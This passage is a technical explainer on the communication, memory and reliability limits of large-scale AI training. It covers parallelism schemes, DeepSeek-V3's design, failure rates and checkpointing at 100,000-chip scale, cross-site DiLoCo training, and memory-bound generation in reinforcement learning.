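For H100s on InfiniBand at 16 bits, the minimum is about 20,000 tokens per copy, and each copy in the example has 80,000. If the developer used four times as many copies without enlarging the batch, each would have only 20,000, which leaves almost no margin. For Rubin chips calculating at 8 bits, with gradients still at 16, the minimum is 78,000 tokens per copy, because their arithmetic speed has increased more than their network bandwidth.

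The rule ignores latency, which matters when many chips exchange small amounts. Bhatele and Nichols, in *Optimizing data movement*, give the time for a ring all-gather, the exchange that makes up the second half of an all-reduce:

time = latency × (N − 1) + (data / bandwidth) × (N − 1)/N

With 1,024 chips and about one successive move per chip, a latency of 5 microseconds per move adds up to about 5 milliseconds. Transferring 100 megabytes at 50 gigabytes per second takes only 2 milliseconds. Other algorithms reduce the latency by using fewer successive moves. Bhatele and Nichols present results from Frontier, an American supercomputer with AMD chips. A better communication library there made training on 1,024 processors 60 per cent faster for a model with 7 billion parameters and 40 per cent faster for one with 13 billion. The gain would probably be smaller for the largest models, because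 models this small leave each processor little to calculate.

### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across chips. A transformer layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block multiplies by two large matrices, with a simple function between them. Each chip holds a slice of the first matrix and the matching slice of the second. It can calculate its share of the intermediate values alone, but its slice of the second matrix produces only part of the sum for each output, so the chips need an all-reduce to add the parts. Attention works similarly, with the heads divided among the chips.

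That makes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. For L layers, a batch of b tokens, a model d numbers wide and groups of T chips, all the chips together receive

8 × L × b × d × (T − 1) words per update

(*Data movement limits to frontier model training* has a 4 instead of the 8 because its simplified layer merges the two blocks into one.) Here every additional token adds traffic, whereas in data parallelism the traffic depends on the number of parameters and does not grow with the batch.

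The next block cannot start without the sum, so these transfers are also harder to hide. Even with perfect overlap, there is a limit to how many chips can usefully share a layer. In the forward pass, each chip performs 24d²/T FLOP per token and receives 8d(T − 1)/T bytes, if the activations have 16 bits. The transfers therefore take no longer than the calculation if

T − 1 ≤ 3 × d × link bandwidth / peak speed

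For a model 8,192 numbers wide on H100s at 16 bits, the limit is 12 chips on NVLink and 2 on InfiniBand. With 8-bit multiplication and 16-bit sums, the limit is 6 chips on the H100's NVLink and 3 on Rubin's. The limit rises in proportion to the model's width. In groups of more than about sixteen chips, developers can cut each matrix into blocks instead of strips, and the traffic per chip then falls with the square root of the number of chips.

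### Pipeline parallelism

In pipeline parallelism, each chip or group of chips takes several consecutive layers, called a stage. Each stage passes activations to the next one in the forward pass and error signals to the previous one in the backward pass. With P stages, data crosses the network only at the P − 1 boundaries between them, so the traffic is just 2 × b × d × (P − 1) words per update.

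The cost is idle time. If a whole batch went through ten stages in one piece, nine stages would be waiting at any moment. Developers therefore cut it into m microbatches that follow one another through the pipeline. The last stage waits P − 1 turns for its first microbatch and then works for m turns, and the backward pass mirrors this, so

idle fraction = (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m)

In a ten-stage pipeline, the chips are idle 47 per cent of the time with 10 microbatches, 18 per cent with 40, and 10 per cent with 80. But the chips must read their weights from memory again for each microbatch. When microbatches shrink to a few hundred tokens, the delay comes from reading memory rather than from waiting for other chips.

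Two methods reduce the idle time without smaller pieces. One is interleaving, which gives each chip several short runs of layers from different parts of the model, so work reaches the last chip sooner. With i runs per chip, the m in the formula becomes i × m. Four runs and 40 microbatches reduce the idle time to 5 per cent but raise the number of boundaries each token crosses from 9 to 39.

The other way is to split the backward pass into its two jobs. The previous stage is waiting for the error signal, g × w, but no other stage needs the weight's gradient, g × x. A chip can therefore send the error signal first and calculate weight gradients later, when it would otherwise be idle. With at least 2P − 1 microbatches, such a schedule can in theory remove the idle time completely, though it takes about twice as much memory as interleaving.

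To compare the traffic of the three methods, suppose each copy in the example has ten stages of eight chips. The model has about 124 layers, and calculation takes 0.6 seconds per update at peak speed.

| Method | Data received per chip and update | Time on NVLink | Time on InfiniBand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 125 copies | 5 GB | 0.01 s | 0.1 s |
| Tensor parallelism, 8 slices | 114 GB | 0.25 s | 2.3 s |
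| Pipeline parallelism, 10 stages | 0.3 GB | 0.001 s | 0.006 s |

Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism within groups of chips joined by fast links, and let data and pipeline parallelism use the slower network. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* estimates that if all links were equally fast, the most efficient way to use sixteen times as many chips would be to have four times as many tensor slices, twice as many model copies and twice as many pipeline stages.

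### Expert parallelism and the all-to-all

In a mixture-of-experts model, developers usually place different experts on different chips. In each layer with experts, a small component called the router picks a few experts for each token. The chips then send the tokens' activations to the chosen experts in an exchange called the dispatch, and a second exchange, the combine, brings the results back. Both are all-to-all exchanges, in which each chip sends different data to every other chip.

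NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the amount that each chip sends per exchange, when each token goes to k experts and E chips share the experts:

tokens on the chip × k × d × (E − 1)/E words

DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 58 mixture-of-experts layers, which require 116 exchanges between chips in the forward pass and as many in the backward pass. Each token is represented by 7,168 numbers and goes to 8 of 256 experts. With 4,096 tokens per chip and one byte per number, each of 64 chips sends the others about 231 megabytes when dispatching tokens to experts in one layer. This takes 0.5 milliseconds at the H100's NVLink speed and 4.6 milliseconds at InfiniBand speed.

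The chips also have less calculation to overlap with the transfers. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so it needs the memory of many chips but gives each one little calculation to do. After the dispatch, an expert may have only about 128 tokens to process, too few to keep the arithmetic units busy. If the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the other chips have to wait for the chip that holds it.

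### Hiding transfers behind calculation

Overlapping calculation with transfers can at best halve the time of a step, and only if the two take equally long. In practice it saves less, because the first calculation has to wait for some data to arrive and the last transfer has to wait for the last calculation. Splitting the work into smaller pieces shortens both waits, but it makes multiplications less efficient and requires more signals between chips to confirm that data has arrived. In tests on GB300 racks, Sul and colleagues found that the best size varied from 512 to 32,768 tokens, depending on the model and the number of tokens per chip. The best size was 1.4 to 3.5 times as fast as the worst.

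Overlapping communication with calculation also takes up part of the chip, because many communication programs run on the same small processors that do the calculations. When NVIDIA's engineers trained DeepSeek-V3 with DeepEP, DeepSeek's own communication library, the library occupied 20 of these processors on each chip and made matrix multiplication about 20 per cent less efficient. Overlap still saved time overall, because on H100s it cut the time that chips spent waiting for expert exchanges from 30–40 per cent of each step to under 5 per cent.

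### Where the fast links end

The slowdown from leaving the fast domain is easiest to see in a single layer. For example, a layer 8,192 numbers wide, with about 805 million weights, might process 8,192 tokens in a forward pass on H100s at 16 bits, using tensor parallelism. This requires 1.3 × 10¹³ FLOP, and each of the layer's two all-reduces sums 134 megabytes of activations.

On eight chips in one server, the layer's calculation takes 1.7 milliseconds, and each chip receives 470 megabytes over NVLink, which takes 1.0 millisecond. On sixteen chips in two servers, the calculation takes half as long, but each chip receives 503 megabytes. If half of that goes over InfiniBand, that half takes 5.0 milliseconds. The layer then takes about three times as long as it did on eight chips, even if calculation and communication overlap perfectly.

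Good software would avoid sending so much over the slow network. The chips in each server can first add up their own results, then exchange only the subtotals with the other server, and then share the totals within each server. This cuts the InfiniBand traffic from 252 megabytes per chip to 34. The table shows the result, along with the case where all sixteen chips have fast links.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Transfers | Total with perfect overlap | Total without overlap |
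|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chips, fast links | 1.7 ms | 1.0 ms | 1.7 ms | 2.7 ms |
| 16 chips, half the traffic on InfiniBand | 0.8 ms | 5.0 ms | 5.0 ms | 5.9 ms |
| 16 chips, subtotals on InfiniBand | 0.8 ms | 1.7 ms | 1.7 ms | 2.5 ms |
| 16 chips, fast links only | 0.8 ms | 1.1 ms | 1.1 ms | 2.0 ms |

With better software, sixteen chips run the layer about as fast as eight, instead of taking three times as long. Doubling the chips helps only when fast links connect all sixteen, and even then the layer runs about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

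### What rack-sized domains have gained

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports measurements of a similar case. NVIDIA's engineers timed expert exchanges on H100s, where exchanges among more than eight chips leave the fast domain, and on GB200 racks, where they stay within it. They compared a standard all-to-all with HybridEP, NVIDIA's library for such exchanges. The table gives the time for one dispatch.

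| Chips sharing the experts | H100, standard | H100, HybridEP | GB200, standard | GB200, HybridEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.27 ms | 0.66 ms | 0.74 ms | 0.39 ms |
| 16 | 5.77 ms | 1.49 ms | 0.74 ms | 0.58 ms |
| 64 | 9.16 ms | 4.63 ms | 0.93 ms | 0.68 ms |

Dispatch takes 4.6 times as long on 16 H100s as on 8 with the standard method, and 2.2 times as long with HybridEP. On the GB200 rack, the standard exchange takes almost the same time for 16 chips as for 8. These are a manufacturer's measurements of its own products, but the jump occurs where one would expect from the bandwidth figures.

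The benefit is harder to isolate for whole training runs. The engineers report that the newer racks process about three times as many tokens per second per chip as H100s. For DeepSeek-V3, useful arithmetic rose 2.8-fold, from 368 to 1,048 trillion FLOP per second per chip, but the newer chip's 8-bit peak is itself 2.3 to 2.5 times as high, depending on the version. For Qwen3-235B, another mixture-of-experts model, the gain at 16 bits was 2.3-fold, no more than the increase in peak speed. Faster arithmetic therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and the larger domain seems to have kept communication from offsetting it.

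The rack also made some workarounds unnecessary. The H100 run used 1,024 chips, needed overlap for its expert exchanges and had to recalculate more activations. The GB200 run used 256 chips and left out the overlap. Its main remaining delay came from the ordinary processors (CPUs), which could not issue instructions to the accelerators fast enough. Both runs forced an even spread of tokens among the experts, so neither had the uneven loads of real training.

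Sul and colleagues, at Stanford University and the software company Cursor, show how much depends on programs written for the rack. In nearly half of their tests, a plain baseline built from standard components beat every specialised system they compared. Most of those systems push data to other chips, a method carried over from slower networks, where it works better than pulling. Each sender then has to signal the receiver that its data has arrived. On fast links, pulling is just as quick and needs no signals between chips, so the team's new system pulls tokens in and pushes results out. It also keeps the CPUs out of the exchange, because they are 1.5 to 3 times slower at common tasks than those in a conventional server.

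On 512 GB300 chips in Cursor's own training setup, these changes raised throughput by 41 per cent, from 761 to 1,070 tokens per second per chip. The hardware was the same in both cases, so the gain does not measure how a rack compares with a set of servers, but it does mean that developers who move old software to new racks can leave much of the faster links' capacity unused.

### DeepSeek-V3: designing around slow links

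DeepSeek had to train on H800s, chips whose links NVIDIA had deliberately slowed. Its cluster had 2,048 of them, in servers of eight. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) puts the practical speed of the H800's NVLink at about 160 gigabytes per second each way and that of InfiniBand at 40. DeepSeek's engineers designed the model's structure and training software together to suit these speeds.

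The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a model without tensor parallelism, the method that most needs fast links. DeepSeek divided the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. Most expert traffic therefore had to cross the InfiniBand links between servers, and communication took about as long as calculation.

To reduce that traffic, the engineers limited the router to choosing experts in at most four servers for each token. Without the limit, a token's eight experts could have been in eight different servers, and the token would have crossed InfiniBand up to eight times. With it, each token crossed InfiniBand once per server, and NVLink then carried it to the right chips inside. Since NVLink was about 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand, a token could reach an average of 3.2 experts in each server before NVLink became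 the slower part. Across four servers that makes about 13 experts, so the model could have used 13 per token instead of 8 without increasing communication time. The engineers also sent activations to the experts at 8 bits instead of 16, which halved the traffic in that direction, but kept 16 bits for the results.

DeepSeek hid the remaining traffic with a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds microbatches into the pipeline from both ends. Each chip works on a forward piece from one microbatch and a backward piece from another, and calculates for one while it communicates for the other. The schedule also shortens the waits at the start and end of a batch. If a backward piece takes twice as long as a forward piece, and half of that time goes on weight gradients, each stage of a 16-stage pipeline idles for the time of 45 forward pieces under an ordinary schedule and about 14 under DualPipe,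 according to formulas in the DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report.

DeepSeek reports that this hid nearly all of the communication. Calculation and communication took about the same time, so a run without overlap would have taken up to twice as long, and the software therefore replaced a good deal of link bandwidth. But DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s, so nobody knows how much the slower links still slowed the training.

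The workarounds had drawbacks. DualPipe keeps two copies of the model's parameters, although spreading the experts over 64 chips kept the extra memory manageable. Communication occupied up to 20 of the 132 small processors on each chip, and the engineers wrote some of the communication code in NVIDIA's low-level instruction language to keep it from interfering with the calculations. Communication already took as long as calculation, so overlap could not hide any more of it, and faster arithmetic on the same links would only have left the chips waiting for data.

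Zhao and colleagues also tried compressing the data further, using a logarithmic number format that was more accurate than ordinary 8-bit formats at the same size. They dropped it because converting numbers to and from it could add 50 to 100 per cent overhead to the exchange. They ask chip makers to build the conversion into the hardware, and to add separate processors for network traffic so that the arithmetic units are free for training.

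## Keeping a warehouse-sized cluster at work

In parallel training, an all-reduce cannot produce a sum until every copy of the model has sent its gradients, so each step takes as long as its slowest chip. If 9,999 chips finish in 1.5 seconds and one takes 1.8, the cluster loses a sixth of its speed.

The larger the cluster, the more likely it is to contain a slow server. If each server has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being slow at a given moment, a cluster of 1,250 servers (10,000 chips) contains at least one slow server 71 per cent of the time. A cluster ten times that size practically always contains one.

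### Why chips fall behind

Slow chips at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, usually have causes other than broken hardware. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,079 of the company's training jobs from early 2024, each on at least 128 chips. It used timing records to simulate how each job would have run if equivalent operations had all taken the same time. Stragglers, the engineers' word for slow workers, made 42.5 per cent of the jobs at least 10 per cent slower. In the worst cases, they wasted 45 per cent of a job's chip time.

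The main causes were uneven work and software pauses. Some pipeline stages had more to calculate than others. Some chips received longer texts, which require more attention computation even when the total number of tokens is the same. Python programs also paused occasionally to clear unused memory. Larger jobs were not slowed more than smaller ones, which suggests that better software could remove much of this loss at any scale.

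Hardware can matter more in other clusters. *Guard* (2026) reports that finding and removing slow servers cut the average training step from 17 seconds to 10. *MCCL* (2026) cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted an average of 72 minutes, long enough to affect thousands of steps.

### How often a cluster fails

A failed chip disrupts training more than a slow one. Its share of the weights and the optimiser's averages is lost, and the other chips wait for results that never arrive. They cannot continue without it because standard communication software fixes the list of participating chips when a job starts. The operator has to replace the server and restart every chip from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, the optimiser's averages and the position in the training data. The chips then repeat every step since that checkpoint.

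If chips fail independently and at the same rate, N chips together fail N times as often as one:

time between failures of the cluster = time between failures of one chip / N

In 2024, Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of that training. Of these, 47 were planned, for example to update firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, faulty HBM 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35.

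Automation handled nearly all of these interruptions, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. Training took up more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time, so each interruption lost less than 17 minutes of training on average. Engineers call the share of time spent training "effective training time" or "goodput". A cluster's output depends on this share multiplied by MFU, which was 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.

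A cluster of 16,384 chips that has 419 failures in 54 days averages one failure per chip every 5.8 years. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have a failure every 5.1 hours, and one of 100,000 chips every 30 minutes.

### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints interrupt training, but rare ones leave more work to repeat after a failure. Suppose each save pauses training for a time C, saves come at intervals of S, the cluster fails once per time M, and a restart takes R. On average, a failure comes halfway between two saves, so it costs S/2 of repeated work. Hence:

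share of time lost ≈ C/S + S/(2M) + R/M

The first two terms have the smallest sum when they are equal, which gives the best interval:

S = √(2 × C × M)

The table applies this to the Llama 3 failure rate, with pauses of 30 seconds and of 1 second.

| | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 5.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Best interval, 30-second pauses | 17 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
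| Lost to saving and repeated steps | 6% | 18% |
| Best interval, 1-second pauses | 3.2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Lost to saving and repeated steps | 1% | 3% |
| Lost to restarts of 10 minutes each | 3% | 33% |

Quick saves keep the amount of repeated work small even at 100,000 chips, but they don't reduce the time spent on restarts, which is a third of the total at that size.

### From 10,000 chips to 100,000

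Recent runs on up to about 32,000 chips have lost little time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97 per cent of three months training. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta reached 95 to 97 per cent on about 32,000 GPUs. HBM had become the leading cause of interruptions in Meta's training, accounting for 23 per cent of them, because Meta had dealt with many of the faults in the GPUs' arithmetic units.

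That run had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight chips per server, this is one per chip every 9.5 years, a much lower rate than for Llama 3. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a job on 100,000 chips would fail every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues put the actual figure at 18 minutes. Assuming proportionality can also overestimate failures. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta figures of 7.9 hours between failures on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours on 16,000, so a job with about sixteen times as many chips failed only about three times as often.

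Failure rates also change as operators learn to run a system. On a cluster of new hardware described in *SIGMA* (2025), the longest uninterrupted run on up to 2,048 accelerators rose from 24 hours in March to 80 in July. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so the engineers excluded those machines before large runs. It reports 99 per cent effective time on thousands of GPUs.

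Restarts get slower as clusters grow. At Meta, setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Finding replacement servers could take five minutes, though keeping spares ready shortened this. The first training step after a restart took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software had to compile programs and prepare data. A full restart at 100,000 GPUs took about 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44 per cent of the time.

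Even that figure leaves out repeated steps. Meta normally saves to storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. At one failure per 18 minutes, a cluster has a 16 per cent chance of running for 33 minutes without a failure, so a run that had to return to those checkpoints would spend most of its time repeating work.

Meta restarts only the part of the cluster that failed. It divides the chips into replicas, each with a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, the other replicas drop its replica from the all-reduce and continue with a smaller batch. Once the failed replica is running again, it copies the current weights from a healthy one while the others calculate the next step. It then contributes a gradient of zero to that step's all-reduce, receives the sum and applies the same update as the other replicas.

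Salpekar and colleagues tested this once on 98,000 H100s in twelve replicas. They estimate that it cuts the complete stall per failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raises effective training time to 80 per cent:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 0.80

In the test, the run stopped for about 3 minutes when the engineers killed a replica and for another 100 seconds when it returned. Stops of that length would leave about 72 per cent of the time productive, less than the estimated 80. The estimate assumes that two later fixes save 90 seconds, but Meta had not yet retested them at full scale. Even at 80 per cent, the lost time equals the work of 20,000 chips.

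In tests using 256 GPUs and models with 3 billion active parameters, training with a changing number of replicas did not noticeably harm the resulting models. The tests were limited to this scale because comparing complete runs at full scale would cost too much.

Some faults produce no error message. A stuck transfer can leave a job hanging, and Wan and colleagues note that the usual communication software waits 30 or 60 minutes before timing out. Some chips also keep running but calculate wrongly. In Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs, such numerical faults caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers after investigations lasting from hours to days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

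### Getting data in and checkpoints out

The chips also rely on storage and CPUs to supply the training data. Text puts little load on either, since a batch in the earlier example is only 40 megabytes. Images and video are much larger, and CPUs have to decode and resize them first. The loading software prepares several batches in advance, so the chips wait only if it falls behind for long enough that these run out.

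Wan and colleagues counted about 55,000 incidents at ByteDance in three months, across 778,135 jobs of all sizes. Overloaded CPUs and shortages of CPU memory made up 21 per cent of the incidents, while storage problems (full disks, disk faults and file system errors) made up 9 per cent. The counts do not measure how long chips spent waiting.

Loading causes longer waits at a restart, when there are no prepared batches and every chip needs its saved state at once. *FFTrainer* (2025) describes restarts in which servers take minutes to load hundreds of gigabytes per GPU, often from remote storage over a slower network than the one used for training. Meta's recovering replicas instead fetch their state from the CPU memory of healthy servers, usually in less time than a 20-second training step. They still have to load their first batch of text after rejoining, which is one reason for the 100-second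 delay in the test.

Chips need to stop for a checkpoint only while they copy their state out of HBM. For the model with 100 billion parameters, the master weights and Adam's averages come to 1.2 terabytes, or 15 gigabytes for each of the 80 chips that hold one copy. Meta's GPUs take about 60 milliseconds to fetch a gigabyte from CPU memory. If copying in the other direction is as fast, the pause lasts 0.9 seconds, and the CPUs can send the data to storage while training continues. If the chips had to wait for storage that accepts 100 gigabytes per second, the pause would last 12 seconds.

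According to Wan and colleagues, training jobs commonly save their state every 30 minutes or every 100 steps. ByteDance's system saves at every step and slows training by less than 0.9 per cent. It keeps backup copies on machines that are unlikely to fail together, so a restarted job does not have to fetch its state from remote storage.

In the runs with 95 to 97 per cent effective time, failures, restarts and loading together took no more than 5 per cent of the time, which limits how much they can matter at up to 32,000 chips. That figure doesn't include delays from batches that arrive late during normal training, which would make steps longer and lower MFU.

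### The largest sites of 2026

Several sites now have far more computing capacity than Meta's test used. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks them by IT power, the electricity their computing hardware can draw. The table also gives Epoch's estimates of capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same amount of arithmetic.

| Site and owner | IT power, November 2026 | Planned IT power | H100-equivalents |
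|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Amazon | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) | 0.8 million |
| Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) | 1.5 million |
| Stargate Abilene, Oracle | 824 MW | – | 1.0 million |

The capacities given for New Carlisle and Abilene are Epoch AI's June projections for late June and November respectively. Epoch expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the ranking of the three sites by power is uncertain. The record computing capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In *Trends in AI*, Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

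The number of physical chips is lower because newer chips are faster. Colossus 2's capacity equals that of about 650,000 B200s. Morales (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that SpaceXAI is heading for nearly 1.44 million GPUs across all its sites, including the 660,000 it is adding this year. The company is building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring them all online.

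A training run may use only part of a large site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection as the site's users. Meta's 98,000 H100s would amount to about a fifteenth of the site's capacity. If a single job ran on 650,000 chips and each chip failed as often as Meta estimated, the job would fail every 2.8 minutes.

Meta has described the network that connected its 98,000 GPUs across four buildings. Switches join the GPUs in each rack, further switches join the racks into zones, and a third layer connects the zones and the buildings. The links between zones and between buildings have about 36% of the capacity needed for all GPUs to use them at full speed. Delays are 7 times as long between racks as within a rack, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. Meta therefore keeps each replica inside one building and sends only the gradient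 sums between buildings.

Synchronous training also makes a site's power demand swing, because thousands of chips start and stop work together. During the Llama 3 run, demand could change almost instantly by tens of megawatts. Meta later added a system to smooth these swings. In the test on 98,000 GPUs, that system accounted for 45 seconds of the stall after the failure.

### Training across several sites

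Operators who need more power than one site can supply may spread a training run over several. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, which rules out tensor parallelism between distant sites. With four all-reduces per layer, a model with 124 layers would spend at least 2.5 seconds per microbatch waiting for signals to travel that distance.

Data parallelism needs only one exchange per step, so a delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters, but the amount of data does. If two sites train copies of the 100-billion-parameter model, each must send the other 200 gigabytes of gradients per step. Over a connection of 5 gigabits per second, this takes 320 seconds, while the step itself takes 1.5 seconds. To exchange the gradients in the time a step takes, the sites would need more than 1,000 gigabits per second in each direction.

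DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, reduces the traffic by exchanging results less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps with an ordinary optimiser such as Adam. The sites then average the changes they have made:

Δ = average over sites of (old weights − new weights)

A second optimiser treats Δ as a gradient and applies it to the old weights, and all sites continue from the result. This optimiser uses momentum, meaning it carries over part of its previous updates, and it produces much better models than simply averaging the sites' weights.

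Exchanging results every H steps divides the total traffic by H, but each exchange still happens all at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the weights into fragments and exchanges them in turn while training continues. With 24 fragments and one exchange per step, each site in the example sends 8.3 gigabytes per step, which still requires about 44 gigabits per second.

Both versions make every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this wait. Groups of chips called learners train independently and send fragments to a central program that runs on CPUs. The program combines the fragments from whichever learners are ready and gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens. If a learner fails, the others keep training, and it receives the updates it missed when it returns.

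However, the model can get worse if the program accepts results too quickly. In a test with two generations of TPU, waiting for all eight learners at every exchange kept the chips busy only 84 per cent of the time. Accepting any single learner's results at once raised this to 100 per cent, but the model's average score on text tests fell from 54.4 to 51.4. Adding a short wait for other learners raised the score to 55.3 without leaving chips idle.

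Google simulated how these methods would cope with failures on very large clusters. The table gives goodput if each chip fails once a year.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synchronous job, stops for each repair | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| One synchronous job, continues with fewer chips | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| Eight independent learners | 98% | 94% | 80% |

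Assuming one failure per chip per year is pessimistic, since Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs implies one per chip every 3.4 years. At Meta's rate, the first column would describe a cluster of about 500,000 chips. But Google also assumes that a job needs only tens of seconds to reorganise itself after a failure, while Meta's restarts took 10 minutes. The simulations are more useful as evidence for independent learners than as predictions of a particular cluster's goodput.

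In the largest run it reports, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Training was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. In direct comparisons at up to 9 billion parameters, models trained this way performed about as well as those trained with ordinary data parallelism. Google's researchers also found that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. But the 9-billion-parameter model, trained on 141 billion tokens, took only about 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly an eight-hundredth of the compute in the 100-billion-parameter example.

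## Reinforcement learning, where memory speed matters most

In the training runs described so far, the model learns from existing text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which developers usually apply afterwards, the model has to write the text it learns from. Memory speed limits most of this writing, though it rarely limits the large matrix products of ordinary training.

### One step of reinforcement learning

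First, the model writes a set of rollouts. A rollout may be an answer to a maths problem, or an agent's whole attempt to fix a program, including the commands it ran and their results. A grader then scores each rollout, for instance by checking the answer or running the program's tests. Finally, the chips run a forward and a backward pass on the rollouts and update the weights to make those with higher scores more likely.

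In one common method, GRPO, the model writes a group of rollouts for the same prompt, and each counts by how far its score lies from the group's average. If two attempts out of eight succeed and score 1, the average is 0.25. The update then makes the tokens of the two successes more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and those of the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.25. (Many versions also divide by the spread of the scores.)

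Developers rarely publish how they divide compute between RL and earlier training, so RL's share is uncertain, but it is clearly large in some cases. *Laminar* (2025) mentions an RL job at xAI on the scale of 200,000 GPUs. MLPerf Training, an industry speed test, now includes RL, according to Koparkar (2026) in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*.

*Laminar* reports that generation takes up to 83.1 per cent of the time in an RL run on reasoning tasks. Writing a token takes one forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter, while learning from it takes 6. If the model learns from every token it writes, generation therefore accounts for only a quarter of the operations. When generation takes 83 per cent of the time, the chips calculate about a fifteenth as fast while generating as they do during the rest of the run.

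### Reading every weight to write one token

Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model generates them one at a time, and the chip has to read every active weight again for each one. The weight update, like ordinary training, processes many tokens at once.

When one Rubin chip writes a single rollout using the model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits per weight, it performs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP and reads 10¹¹ bytes for each token. That is 2 FLOP per byte, whereas the roofline rule shows that Rubin needs about 910 to reach its peak speed. For each token, reading the weights takes 5.2 milliseconds and the arithmetic about 0.01, so the chip writes at most 192 tokens per second and runs at 0.2 per cent of its peak speed.

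If the chip generates 256 rollouts at once, it uses each weight it reads for 256 tokens. This raises the arithmetic intensity to 512 FLOP per byte, and the chip reaches 56 per cent of its peak computing speed. Total output is 256 times as high as with one rollout, and each rollout runs as fast as it would alone.

Mixture-of-experts models benefit less from generating many rollouts at once. If each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, 256 rollouts give each expert only eight tokens on average. The chip still reads nearly all of the experts' weights, so it does about as much computation per byte as it would for an ordinary model writing eight rollouts.

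### The key-value cache

The chip also has to read the context. To write a token, attention needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Recalculating them every time would be very wasteful, so the chip stores them in a key-value cache. Each token adds

2 × layers × numbers per key × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value of the same size. The example model has about 124 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide. Many models let several attention heads share one set of keys and values. If eight heads share each set, a key has 1,024 numbers per layer, and the cache grows by 254 kilobytes per token at 8 bits. A rollout of 30,000 tokens then takes up 7.6 gigabytes.

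Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM, and the weights leave 188 free, enough for about 740,000 tokens. With 256 rollouts, the memory is full once each reaches about 2,900 tokens. If each rollout runs to 30,000 tokens, only 24 fit.

A full cache also takes time to read. All the rollouts share the weights, but each has its own cache, so running more rollouts doesn't raise the intensity of cache reads, which stays at 16 FLOP per byte in the example. The table shows the time the chip needs to add one token to every rollout.

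| Rollouts on one Rubin | Data read | Reading | Arithmetic | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, just started | 100 GB | 5.2 ms | 0.01 ms | 0.2% |
| 256, just started | 100 GB | 5.2 ms | 2.9 ms | 56% |
| 256, at 2,900 tokens | 288 GB | 15 ms | 3.1 ms | 21% |
| 24, at 30,000 tokens | 283 GB | 15 ms | 0.4 ms | 3% |

Model designers can shrink the cache. Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, compresses each token's keys and values into a short vector. Based on the figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the compressed cache takes up about 33 kilobytes per token, an eighth of the size in the example. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that when a rack of 72 GB200 chips generates text with this model, reading memory takes longer than the arithmetic, however many requests the rack handles at once.

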